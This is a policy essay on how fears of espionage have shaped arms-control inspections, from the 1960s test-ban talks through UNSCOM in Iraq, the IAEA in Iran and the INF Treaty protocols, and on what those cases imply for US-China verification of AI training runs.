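Instruments that verify more with less intrusion could make agreements easier to reach, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that this depends on where the instruments are. Better satellites help because they collect the same pictures with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relies on them adds no new risk. They can also make inspections easier to accept, because a host loses nothing by admitting inspectors to a base whose location everyone already knows.

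When an instrument operates inside its facility, the host needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what the instrument collects and confirm that the limit holds. The host has only partial control over a human inspector. It can choose the inspector's route and confiscate notes, but it cannot control where the inspector looks or check what he or she remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution is easier to control. A secret or poorly understood device is worse, because the inspecting side may have to explain how it works to reassure the host, and could give away its own secrets by doing so. An older, familiar device may therefore be more acceptable than a better one.

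Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI monitoring tools to make them less likely. AI could sift inspection data faster, but the host would not know what a rival's software could extract from the data. Daley adds that a rival can store the data and analyse them again with later systems. An expert system in 2030 might infer how the host had organised its training from power readings that reveal nothing of value this year. The host therefore has to judge each disclosure by what future software might infer from it, which nobody can estimate well.

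### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspections and spying concerned nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had long regarded such visits as a cover for espionage, and had rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights for the same reason. Coe and Vaynman record in their appendix that Soviet negotiators in the test-ban talks argued that compulsory inspections would collect information unrelated to testing.

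By late 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was willing to accept two or three inspections a year. The United States had asked for 12 to 20, then eight to ten. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four, and may have thought his offer already matched the American position. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned no figure below eight.

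In his December 1962 letter to Khrushchev, released the following month, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and promised to keep the treaty separate from any search for other information about the Soviet Union. He also said he did not fully understand why inspections caused Khrushchev such difficulty. Khrushchev replied in January that inspections were generally unnecessary and that the Soviet Union had agreed to a few only to reach a settlement.

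By April the West had come down to seven inspections a year. In a joint letter sent in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the remaining gap should not be impossible to close. But Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the procedures for later, while the West would not fix a number until it knew how inspectors would work. The letter suggested a quota spread over several years. A press report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, and said Khrushchev had hinted at withdrawing the existing Soviet offer.

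The treaty the powers signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors on Soviet soil.

### Sincere fear or convenient excuse?

Private records suggest that the fear of spying was real. In 1951 the CIA advised the American government that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets, and it recommended limits on what inspectors could see. In 1963 a top-secret American paper concluded that the Soviet Union's main worry about inspections was military, because access to its territory might help the United States choose targets. The paper was not written for the public, and American officials had no reason to present Soviet motives favourably. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military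 secrets, also fits this conclusion.

Both governments also used the issue tactically. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe at home, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, which is odd for a leader concerned mainly with espionage, because what inspectors saw would have depended more on rules about routes and escorts than on the number of inspections. Kennedy's offer of precautions also didn't change the number the Soviet Union would accept. Khrushchev may have doubted that the precautions would work, or the number may have become a matter of prestige.

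In August 1986 the Soviet leadership argued over whether to admit inspectors to its forces in Europe. The chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that they would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders concluded that the armed forces were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than the country from danger, and overruled him. His objection still had some basis, because knowing that the divisions were disorganised would help an enemy. Officials can be sincere about a risk and still exaggerate it when their own failures are among the secrets. AI companies that warn their governments about inspections will have similarly mixed motives.

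Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, gives politics a larger role. In Daley's summary, she argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Scientists knew, for example, that a cheat could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and called the treaty unverifiable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Both sides relied on real science, but neither could use it to work out the right number of inspections.

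Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels matter only because access is dangerous. If access were harmless, each government could grant whatever its rival's most suspicious faction demanded. This reply works against sceptics who want better evidence, but not against opponents of any agreement, who can always ask for more. Trachtenberg (2025), for example, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that rivals with conflicting aims cannot make meaningful agreements at all. The ban on intermediate-range missiles is a strong counterexample, since its signatories had been rivals for four decades.

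The records support a limited version of Coe and Vaynman's argument. Fear of spying explains why Moscow wanted few inspections and why Washington hesitated over some of its own proposals, but not why the two sides could not agree on a number between three and seven a year, when the difference was four escorted trips to small areas of a very large country.

### A loop in AI verification

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, claims that these problems make one another worse in AI. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. The host country fears what a rival could infer from its records, so it releases fewer of them. The inspecting side becomes less certain that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access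 and revives the host's fear. Advances in AI speed up the cycle because they improve both the analysis of inspection data and the means of evasion.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors would receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the host could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. For example, a host might let a device process a month of power readings on site and report only whether they were consistent with the declared work. Daley also wants independent teams to test possible methods of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents cannot raise the same technical doubt again whenever a deal is close.

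The loop is plausible, but Daley's claim about AI is a forecast drawn from other weapons, and history does not show that a host's fear must lead to less evidence. It can also lead to better-designed access. In the test-ban talks, the American demand fell from about 20 inspections to seven. In the 1980s, negotiators replaced a demand to inspect missile sites anywhere with a much narrower arrangement, which made a treaty possible.

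Filtering has limits, which Daley partly concedes. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" whether filtering would work for a whole system facing a hostile state. Even brief answers can reveal more when repeated. A monthly yes or no reveals very little, but a certificate for every large training run would show how often the host builds a new model. A rival could also combine these answers with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases, which no filter at the site can control.

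Filtering cannot help when the evidence of compliance is itself the secret. Vaynman's example is a treaty that requires a state to reveal where its bases are, which also gives its enemy a list of targets. A declared chip count raises the same problem. The two sides can only decide whether they are willing to reveal the count, perhaps as a range instead of an exact number.

The inspecting side may object to filtering too. An inspector with free access might notice an unexplained cable or a locked room, while a filtered report covers only the questions negotiators thought to ask. A host that controls the filter might also tamper with it. The more the filter removes, the more the inspecting side has to trust it. The host has to trust it too, although a filter that only exposed theft afterwards might be enough against an adversary that won't steal if it expects to be caught.

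Daley suggests that the two countries test such systems together before they negotiate a treaty. As a precedent, a group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete ban on nuclear tests. AI is changing too quickly for two decades of preparation, and the arms control institutions those scientists could rely on have since weakened. The last binding agreement that gave the United States and Russia a view of each other's strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

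Making inspections safe from spying would still not give both countries a reason to sign. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that analysts should ask why rivals would negotiate before asking how to verify an agreement. Daley accepts this and assumes that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid surprises. That assumption is reasonable if each expects the other to catch up soon. But a country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to declare its training runs, however little inspectors could learn.

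## Have inspectors been used as spies?

Western inspectors never searched for nuclear tests in Khrushchev's Soviet Union, so nobody learned whether his suspicions were justified. Iraq in the 1990s provides better evidence. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM also helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1999 American officials admitted that they had received intelligence through UNSCOM, and The Washington Post reported that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network without telling its chairman.

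Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, so it had far less say over its inspectors than the United States or China would have. But AI inspections could easily depend on a few governments for people and equipment, as UNSCOM did, because much of the expertise is in the countries that would be inspecting each other.

### A commission on loan

UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records and take samples away. The commission had few staff and little equipment of its own. In *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000), Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, said that governments lent much of the staff because the Security Council did not want a permanent bureaucracy.

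Lynch (1999) reported in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that inspectors signed contracts promising not to reveal their findings to their own governments. This was a lot to ask of people who expected to return to work for those governments. In 1991 Ekéus found American team leaders reporting directly to Washington and, by his own account, stopped it. His Australian successor, Richard Butler, said in an interview with Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that staff from countries other than the United States had leaked assessments to their governments, but he gave no names.

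About 40 states assisted UNSCOM in some form. From August 1991 the United States provided a U-2 spy plane, and American analysts studied its photographs. With UNSCOM's permission, inspectors later took some of the photographs to Israel for analysis, and Iraq protested.

Britain supported the inspectors under the codename Operation Rockingham. A small unit in its Defence Intelligence Staff briefed some of them, and an officer in Bahrain arranged to debrief team members when they left Iraq. In 2003 Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, alleged that the unit had selected misleading intelligence to keep suspicion of Iraq alive. John Morrison, who founded the unit, called this baseless and said its only aim was to give inspectors leads. In 2004 an official British inquiry confirmed the debriefings but did not support Ritter's charge. British intelligence was therefore openly collecting information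 from members of an international inspection team, whatever it later did with it.

### From weapons searches to military eavesdropping

UNSCOM began eavesdropping because Iraq was hiding things from it. Inspectors would approach a site and find that trucks had just left, and a senior Iraqi defector revealed in 1995 how elaborate the concealment was. The units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened for warnings about inspectors would also hear how Saddam's guards worked. Ekéus said he explained this to members of the Security Council in early 1997.

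The fullest account of the radio operation is a Washington Post article by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. In 1995 Ritter, a former US Marine, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and in 1996 Ekéus approved their use. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, according to TIME, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came back too late for inspectors to catch a moving truck, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq's concealment system worked.

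Ekéus soon stopped seeing much of the material. In September 1996 he complained in a memo to the CIA director that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January and had received none of the data. Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*.

By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders feared that inspectors could be killed if Iraqi guards found the scanners. In the spring of 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic receivers, which sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. The United States allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to the weapons search and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise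 Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not check this for itself, although its staff became so suspicious that American officials invited them to the NSA to look at raw material.

The changes had practical justifications, such as the inspectors' safety and the difficulty of decoding the messages. But by the end, UNSCOM was providing cover for a listening post and saw only the intelligence from it that Washington chose to share.

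The camera network is a more serious case, because UNSCOM's chairmen had not agreed to any eavesdropping there. The commission monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by video, and until March 1996 its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. UNSCOM then began, with Iraq's consent, to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the stations worked for intelligence agencies and had hidden antennas in them, placing some near important Iraqi military communication links.

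The antennas picked up microwave signals, which travel in narrow beams between hilltops and are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. These inspections therefore gave American intelligence access to traffic that it could not easily have obtained otherwise. Much of the traffic concerned ordinary infantry and armoured forces. An UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

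American officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery was unlikely and the stakes in Iraq were high. A covert adversary would reason the same way. The officials appear to have underestimated the chance of exposure. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when U-2 planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted signals and told Tehran that Americans might be running an intelligence operation from the UN building. British intelligence intercepted the Iranian message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. The operation became public only when American officials talked to a reporter.

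### Admissions and denials

The radio story broke on 6 January 1999. Confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said he was convinced that Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security forces. American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence but described it as a byproduct of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam, and a senior official told reporters that the United States had not put anyone on the teams to act as its agent.

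The denials weakened after Gellman's report on the camera relays appeared on 2 March. A week before the report, a State Department spokesman had dismissed spying charges as Iraqi propaganda. After it, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known about it.

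Ekéus defended the radio operation, which he said the UN had run and controlled in his time, but did not believe the story about the relays. The stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and Iraqi counterintelligence officers regularly took them apart, so Ekéus thought they would have spotted any part that did not belong. The objection is reasonable, and Gellman had no hidden antenna to examine and relied on unnamed officials and classified documents. But an extra antenna in a radio relay would be easier to disguise than almost any other spying device.

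Butler at first denied approving any help that served a government's own purposes. By July he accepted that there was a credible case that someone had added an extra circuit to equipment lent to UNSCOM, but said he could not know what had happened behind his back. He insisted that he had reduced the use of outside intelligence in 1998 to protect the commission's reputation.

Ritter had resigned in August 1998. He said the United States had bullied its way into control of the radio operation and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he left. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter but not UNSCOM, partly because of a federal investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. Butler accused Ritter of inventing meetings and claiming to have been in rooms where he was not. Ritter's account of the takeover nevertheless agrees with what American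 officials told the Post about its timing and who controlled the data, though his statements about other people's motives have less support.

| Claim about UNSCOM | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units | Ekéus approved it and American officials confirmed it | Established |
| From spring 1998 Washington controlled the intercepts and kept some of them | American officials and Ritter agree, though Butler denied handing over control | Very well supported |
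| American technicians hid antennas in the camera relays | Unnamed officials and classified documents; Ekéus disbelieved it | Probable |
| Staff from other countries leaked to their governments | Butler said he knew of cases but gave no names | Probable |
| The intercepts helped choose bombing targets in December 1998 | The targets included units that UNSCOM had studied | Unproven |

The last claim is that the intercepts guided the bombing in Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British air strikes. Bombs hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal protection. Lynch found this claim unclear, and these were obvious targets in any case. Vest and Madsen (1999) were more certain that Washington had taken over the eavesdropping to prepare for air strikes, though they noted that press accounts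 disagreed about which agencies and techniques were involved.

### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq had long called the inspectors spies and had used the charge to refuse them entry to sites, including the ruling party's headquarters. What came out in 1999 makes Coe and Vaynman's account of Saddam's fears look more reasonable. Saddam was wrong to think that all of UNSCOM was an American operation, but the inspections could expose the people who protected him, as he feared.

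The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, because they gave its opponents an argument that its supporters could not easily answer. Vest and Madsen wrote that the revelations killed the commission, but the order of events suggests a more limited effect. Iraq had stopped cooperating with disarmament work in August 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the air strikes and several weeks before the first press reports. Russia, China and France already wanted a softer approach. Butler left at the end of June 1999, and that December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body, UNMOVIC.

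The new body, UNMOVIC, tried to reduce governments' influence over its staff. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, had recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan. UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, made UNSCOM veterans compete with outside applicants. Some governments wanted him to hire none of the veterans, but he thought a completely new staff would lose too much knowledge of Iraq's programmes.

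Funding changed less between UNSCOM and UNMOVIC than the politics around it suggested. Ekéus pointed out that Iraqi money had paid for UNSCOM, first from frozen assets and later from oil sales, and that Iraqi oil would also pay for UNMOVIC.

Blix's biggest change was to the handling of intelligence, as he explained to Scoblic and Rice in *Anticipating Inspections*. He had the impression that UNSCOM had many entry points for intelligence and several groups handling it. UNMOVIC would have one specialist to receive it, and only that person and Blix would automatically see everything. The government that supplied a tip would decide whether inspectors could use it. UNMOVIC would give nothing in return, and Blix promised to throw out anyone secretly working for another agency. He also said that finding Saddam or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns was not part of the job.

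Blix conceded that information could not flow only from intelligence agencies to inspectors, because inspectors would have to tell the agencies what they were interested in. A list of questions can reveal what inspectors have found. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, whose members included the United States and Britain. But Britain's Rockingham unit, which continued to send assessments to the inspectors, stopped briefing and debriefing them individually and received no official feedback.

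Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, and its inspectors left shortly before the American-led invasion in March 2003. Four months of inspections is too short a time to show how well Blix's rules would have worked over a longer period. The rules also could not stop anyone from spying on UNMOVIC from outside. Australian press reports later alleged that American and British agencies had tapped Blix's telephone.

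### Iran and the IAEA

Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA, with much less public evidence. The agency employs its own inspectors, although its ordinary rules let a state object to individuals. In 2019 Iran cancelled an inspector's accreditation, saying that a detector at its Natanz enrichment plant had found traces of explosives on her. The agency disputed that account. In September 2023 Iran withdrew approval from about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. It cited political pressure from the United States and three European governments, so this was closer to retaliation than to an espionage charge. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the move disproportionate and unprecedented.

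The accusations became more serious in 2025. Shortly before Israel attacked in June, Iranian media said that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA sharing confidential information with Israel. After the war, an Iranian member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, claimed that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. Neither claim has the kind of support that American officials gave to the charges about UNSCOM. A hidden chip would be easy to show to independent experts, so Iran's failure to do so counts against Nabavian's claim. Leaks are harder to prove or disprove because a copied document may not show who passed it on.

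Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during the twelve-day war in June 2025. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). By November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

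Iran's main argument now applies even to honest inspectors. In November it told member states that there was no solid guarantee against the use of inspection findings for further attacks, since the United States would inevitably learn of them as a member of the IAEA's board (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, The Jerusalem Post). An inspector who followed every rule and accurately reported which tunnels still held uranium could thereby help an air force that had already bombed the site.

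Iran also complained about a new American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The offer covers facilities, equipment and personnel, and includes possible relocation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Slams US's 'Repugnant' $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info* (2026). If anything, the reward suggests Washington is not getting all it wants from the IAEA, but it also gives anyone who handles inspection data a reason to sell it.

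Iran's worry about confidentiality has some basis. On 13 November the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and journalists saw it the same day. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described the report in detail. The leak revealed the agency's conclusions and probably came from a government, so stricter searches of inspectors would not have prevented it.

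The IAEA replies that Iran has a legal duty to let it in. Grossi repeated this at the Security Council in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency says it could resume work at short notice and has suggested gradual, technical steps. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador says this blames the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

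Iran has good reason to fear another attack, but it also has an obvious interest in hiding how much of its uranium survived. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether the plant holds nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

### Three kinds of misuse

The Iraqi and Iranian disputes involve three different problems that people often call spying. An inspector may collect secrets for a home government. A member state may exploit the whole inspectorate, for example by supplying its equipment. Or an honest inspector's findings may later help someone choose targets.

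| Misuse | Best evidence | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector spies | Butler's knowledge of leaks by UNSCOM staff; Iran's charges are unproven | Escorts, searches, dismissal |
| A member state exploits the inspectorate | American control of UNSCOM's radio intercepts, and probably the camera relays | Control over who builds the equipment and who receives the data |
| Honest findings help with targeting | Suspected in Iraq in 1998 and feared by Iran; not proven in either case | Collecting and reporting less detail |

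A safeguard against one of these problems can be useless against another. Iraq could have searched every UNSCOM inspector at the airport without finding the antennas, because they arrived as part of a system Iraq had agreed to. Blix's rules might have kept the NSA's receivers out of the inspectors' offices, but they would not address Iran's complaint, because the IAEA is supposed to tell its board what it finds.

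If the United States and China inspected each other directly, the inspectors would work openly for their own governments. There would be no neutral body for a member state to exploit, but nothing would stop the inspectors' reports, including accurate descriptions of a data centre's cooling plant, from reaching intelligence officers and military planners. An international inspectorate could withhold such details and report only on compliance. But it would need cameras, meters and engineers, and the two countries it was inspecting would be the obvious suppliers.

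Proof that inspectors have been used as spies is rare. UNSCOM is the only case discussed here in which the accused government admitted a substantial part of the charge, and the most damaging allegation in that case rests on anonymous sources. The IAEA has inspected many countries for decades without a comparable admission. There are probably more cases than we know of, since successful spying stays secret and American officials themselves revealed the operation in Iraq. Still, the known cases are a poor basis for assuming that every inspector is a spy.

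False accusations are easy to make and hard to refute. Governments seldom discuss intelligence, so an innocent one may refuse to comment just as a guilty one would. Refuting them became harder in early 1999, when the State Department stopped denying the charges only a week after calling them propaganda. Butler chose not to answer Iraqi claims that the UN had spread germs among the population, for fear of drawing attention to them.

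When a spying accusation stops inspections, the inspecting side loses information whether or not the accusation is true. Iraq had no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspectors for almost four years, and when it later denied having banned weapons, few people in Washington believed it. In Iran, the IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The accusations did not cause these gaps by themselves, but they gave each government a reason to prolong them. A much shorter gap could matter for AI, because a large training run can take about 90 days. A host that wanted to hide one could accuse an inspector of spying and finish the run while the two governments argued.

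## How did the United States and the Soviet Union admit each other's missile inspectors?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's missile inspectors, whereas Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing a war. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty is the closest precedent for the United States and China admitting each other's inspectors into AI facilities. It opened 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones to the other side's inspectors, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles between them (National Security Archive 2019).

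### The spying debate

The United States had asked for inspections for more than 30 years, and the Soviet Union had usually refused. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and American officials were surprised when the Soviet Union accepted. The National Security Archive's declassified records show that Gorbachev then offered more access than the Americans wanted.

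In August the United States cut back its own verification demands. The State Department explained that a complete ban would be easier to check than the earlier plan, which would have left each side 100 warheads. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*) that the old proposal would have let Moscow spy on Western sites unrelated to the treaty. Both explanations are credible. Under a complete ban a single missile proves a violation, so inspectors don't need a running count of every missile, and the host can admit them to fewer places.

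The talks also continued despite a spy scandal. That spring the Senate urged Secretary of State George Shultz not to visit Moscow because Marines who guarded the American embassy there had been accused of spying. Shultz went anyway, and the case against the Marines turned out to rest on coerced, false confessions.

After the treaty was signed, the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported fears of spying on both sides. A Soviet defector said that Soviet officials who toured American aircraft factories some years earlier had worn special adhesives on the soles of their shoes and left with metal filings that showed which alloys the factories used. An American official said that before foreign visitors came to a Soviet chemical depot at Shikhany, the hosts repaved the roads, painted the walls and brushed the ground so that nobody could take samples. These accounts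 show why escorts worried about physical samples as well as photographs, though the first depends on one defector, the second on one unnamed official, and neither concerned an INF inspection.

American intelligence agencies mainly wanted to understand Soviet production and logistics. They had estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 30 launchers for one class of shorter-range missile, and the Soviets then declared 82 in operation. Soviet inspectors would look for American technology, including stealth materials, radar, computer data and efficient factory layouts. A Pentagon official said inspectors could enter every building at an Air Force plant in San Diego, though only a few of them made launchers for the banned cruise missiles.

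William Harris of RAND predicted that the Soviets would collect more information but that the Americans would gain more from each piece, because the Soviet Union was so closed. Other experts thought the United States would lose slightly more, since its technology was ahead. Nobody had a way to measure this. Both governments concluded that the benefits of inspections outweighed the risks. Neither wanted to give its own conservatives an argument against the treaty, which is a reason to treat their public calm with some caution.

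The United States and China would face a similar exchange. One important difference is that missile inspectors had little reason to enter research laboratories, where the secrets that are easiest to carry away are kept.

### From the list of names to the signed report

Most of the rules for a visit come from the INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Within a day of the treaty taking effect, each government gave the other a list of up to 200 inspectors, all its own citizens, with separate lists for aircrew and for the inspectors who would live beside a factory. The host had 20 days to check the names, and the protocol did not require it to explain a refusal.

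START, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, made refusals harder. Under its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a host could reject a visiting inspector only if that person was under indictment there, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled by the host before. A suspected intelligence officer with a clean record could therefore enter. But the limit also prevented a host from excluding the other side's most experienced inspectors, which Iran did to the IAEA in 2023. A host could still reject aircrew for any reason, as well as resident monitors, who had much more time to look around and make friends.

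The first American inspection team, led by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on 1 July 1988. Harahan writes that Washington had sent notice 16 hours before the team's expected arrival, giving the inspectors' names and the time at which Kelley would name the site. Soviet counterintelligence therefore had the inspectors' names before it knew which site they would visit.

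Escorts met each team at the airport and examined its equipment in front of the inspectors. They kept anything that could be used for a purpose unrelated to the inspection locked up until the team left the country. Equipment left between visits stayed in storage that opened only with two keys, one from each side. Under START, the host could impound a suspicious item at once, and the two sides wrote down their disagreement for diplomats to settle later.

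In the first round of INF inspections, the team leader named the site between four and 48 hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. That was enough time to cover up unrelated secrets, but moving a group of large missiles so quickly would risk detection by satellite. A data centre's operator could use the same nine hours to stop a forbidden training run and load permitted work. Inspectors of AI facilities would therefore need a reliable record of what the chips had been running before the visit.

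An ordinary INF team had no more than ten members. The host gave them a safety briefing of up to an hour, told them how many banned items were present and handed over a diagram of their locations. The inspectors then had 24 hours, which the escorts could extend by eight. They could split into groups of two or more, but the escorts, some of whom worked at the site, controlled their movements. START went further by barring inspectors from speaking to the host's staff except through an escort, which made it harder for them to find and cultivate sources.

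Inspectors could enter any building or container large enough to hold a banned missile, or a stage, launcher or support equipment for one. They could measure only the outside of smaller objects. This rule protected every document, computer and small component on the site without anyone having to list them. It would protect much less in a data centre, because the chips and storage drives that inspectors would need to examine are small.

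Both sides signed each measurement as it was taken, and in one class of inspection the host's staff did all the measuring. The inspectors wrote a factual report within four hours of finishing. The team leader and an escort signed it, each government kept a copy, and the host could add comments. If a question remained open, the report included the host's explanation and any photographs.

The protocol gave much less protection against what inspectors remembered or wrote down. They could not reveal their findings without their own government's permission, but this only kept the findings from the public, not from intelligence agencies. Their papers were inviolable, so escorts could search a suitcase but not read a notebook. This was tolerable when the notes concerned the length of a missile, but it would leave a large gap in an agreement meant to protect AI training methods. An inspector who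 abused the rule would normally be sent home rather than prosecuted, because inspectors had diplomatic immunity.

### Measuring tapes and shrouds

START's negotiators listed the tools inspectors could bring, down to the spare batteries. According to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American team on an ordinary inspection could bring five 30-metre measuring tapes, ten shorter ones, ten plumb bobs and two cameras. Each inspector could also carry a torch, a compass and a pocket calculator. The list included ten plastic bags to keep rain off the radiation detectors. The host supplied the satellite receivers, which removed one obvious place for the visitors to hide a transmitter.

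Inspectors could not take their own photographs. Under the INF protocol, an escort used the visitors' instant camera, which made two prints, one for each side. Under START, inspectors could first look through the viewfinder to check that the right object was in focus. The host therefore knew which images had left the site, and the inspectors knew that nobody had swapped the picture.

A closed list works well for simple tools because an escort can quickly see that a measuring tape has no other function. AI inspectors would probably need computers and network equipment, and listing a device by name would not show what its chips and software could do.

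The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, also gave hosts an explicit right to cover sensitive objects. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, as reproduced in British law, restrict photography of sensitive points.

The host's right to cover objects could have let it hide banned missiles. During some inspections, the INF protocol therefore required the host to show that any shrouded object large enough to be a banned missile was something else. The host could lift part of the cover, weigh the object, let inspectors measure it or use another method that satisfied them. Because the host chose the method, it could protect the sensitive part.

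An AI host could likewise cover a cooling system while inspectors counted the racks around it. But the method works only if an outward property, such as length or weight, can rule out a violation, and no outward property of a rack can rule out forbidden training.

### Thirty inspectors at the gate

The treaty's most unusual arrangement was portal monitoring, in which inspectors live beside a factory and check what leaves without going inside. The United States had dropped the idea in August 1987. Negotiators revived it late in the talks because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, also assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked similar from outside, so the Soviet Union might have cheated by shipping SS-20s in SS-25 containers.

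Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in a region closed to foreigners, and the Soviets went to the Hercules rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Harahan describes the American compound at Votkinsk as about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. Inspectors watched the exits around the clock and patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres, always working in pairs.

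The United States enclosed 185 acres of the Hercules plant at Magna with a nine-foot double fence. The plant still made other rocket motors, so the fence separated the area that had made motors for the banned Pershing II from the rest of the complex. Harahan reports that Hercules trained its employees in security precautions before the Soviet inspectors arrived, and that 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week.

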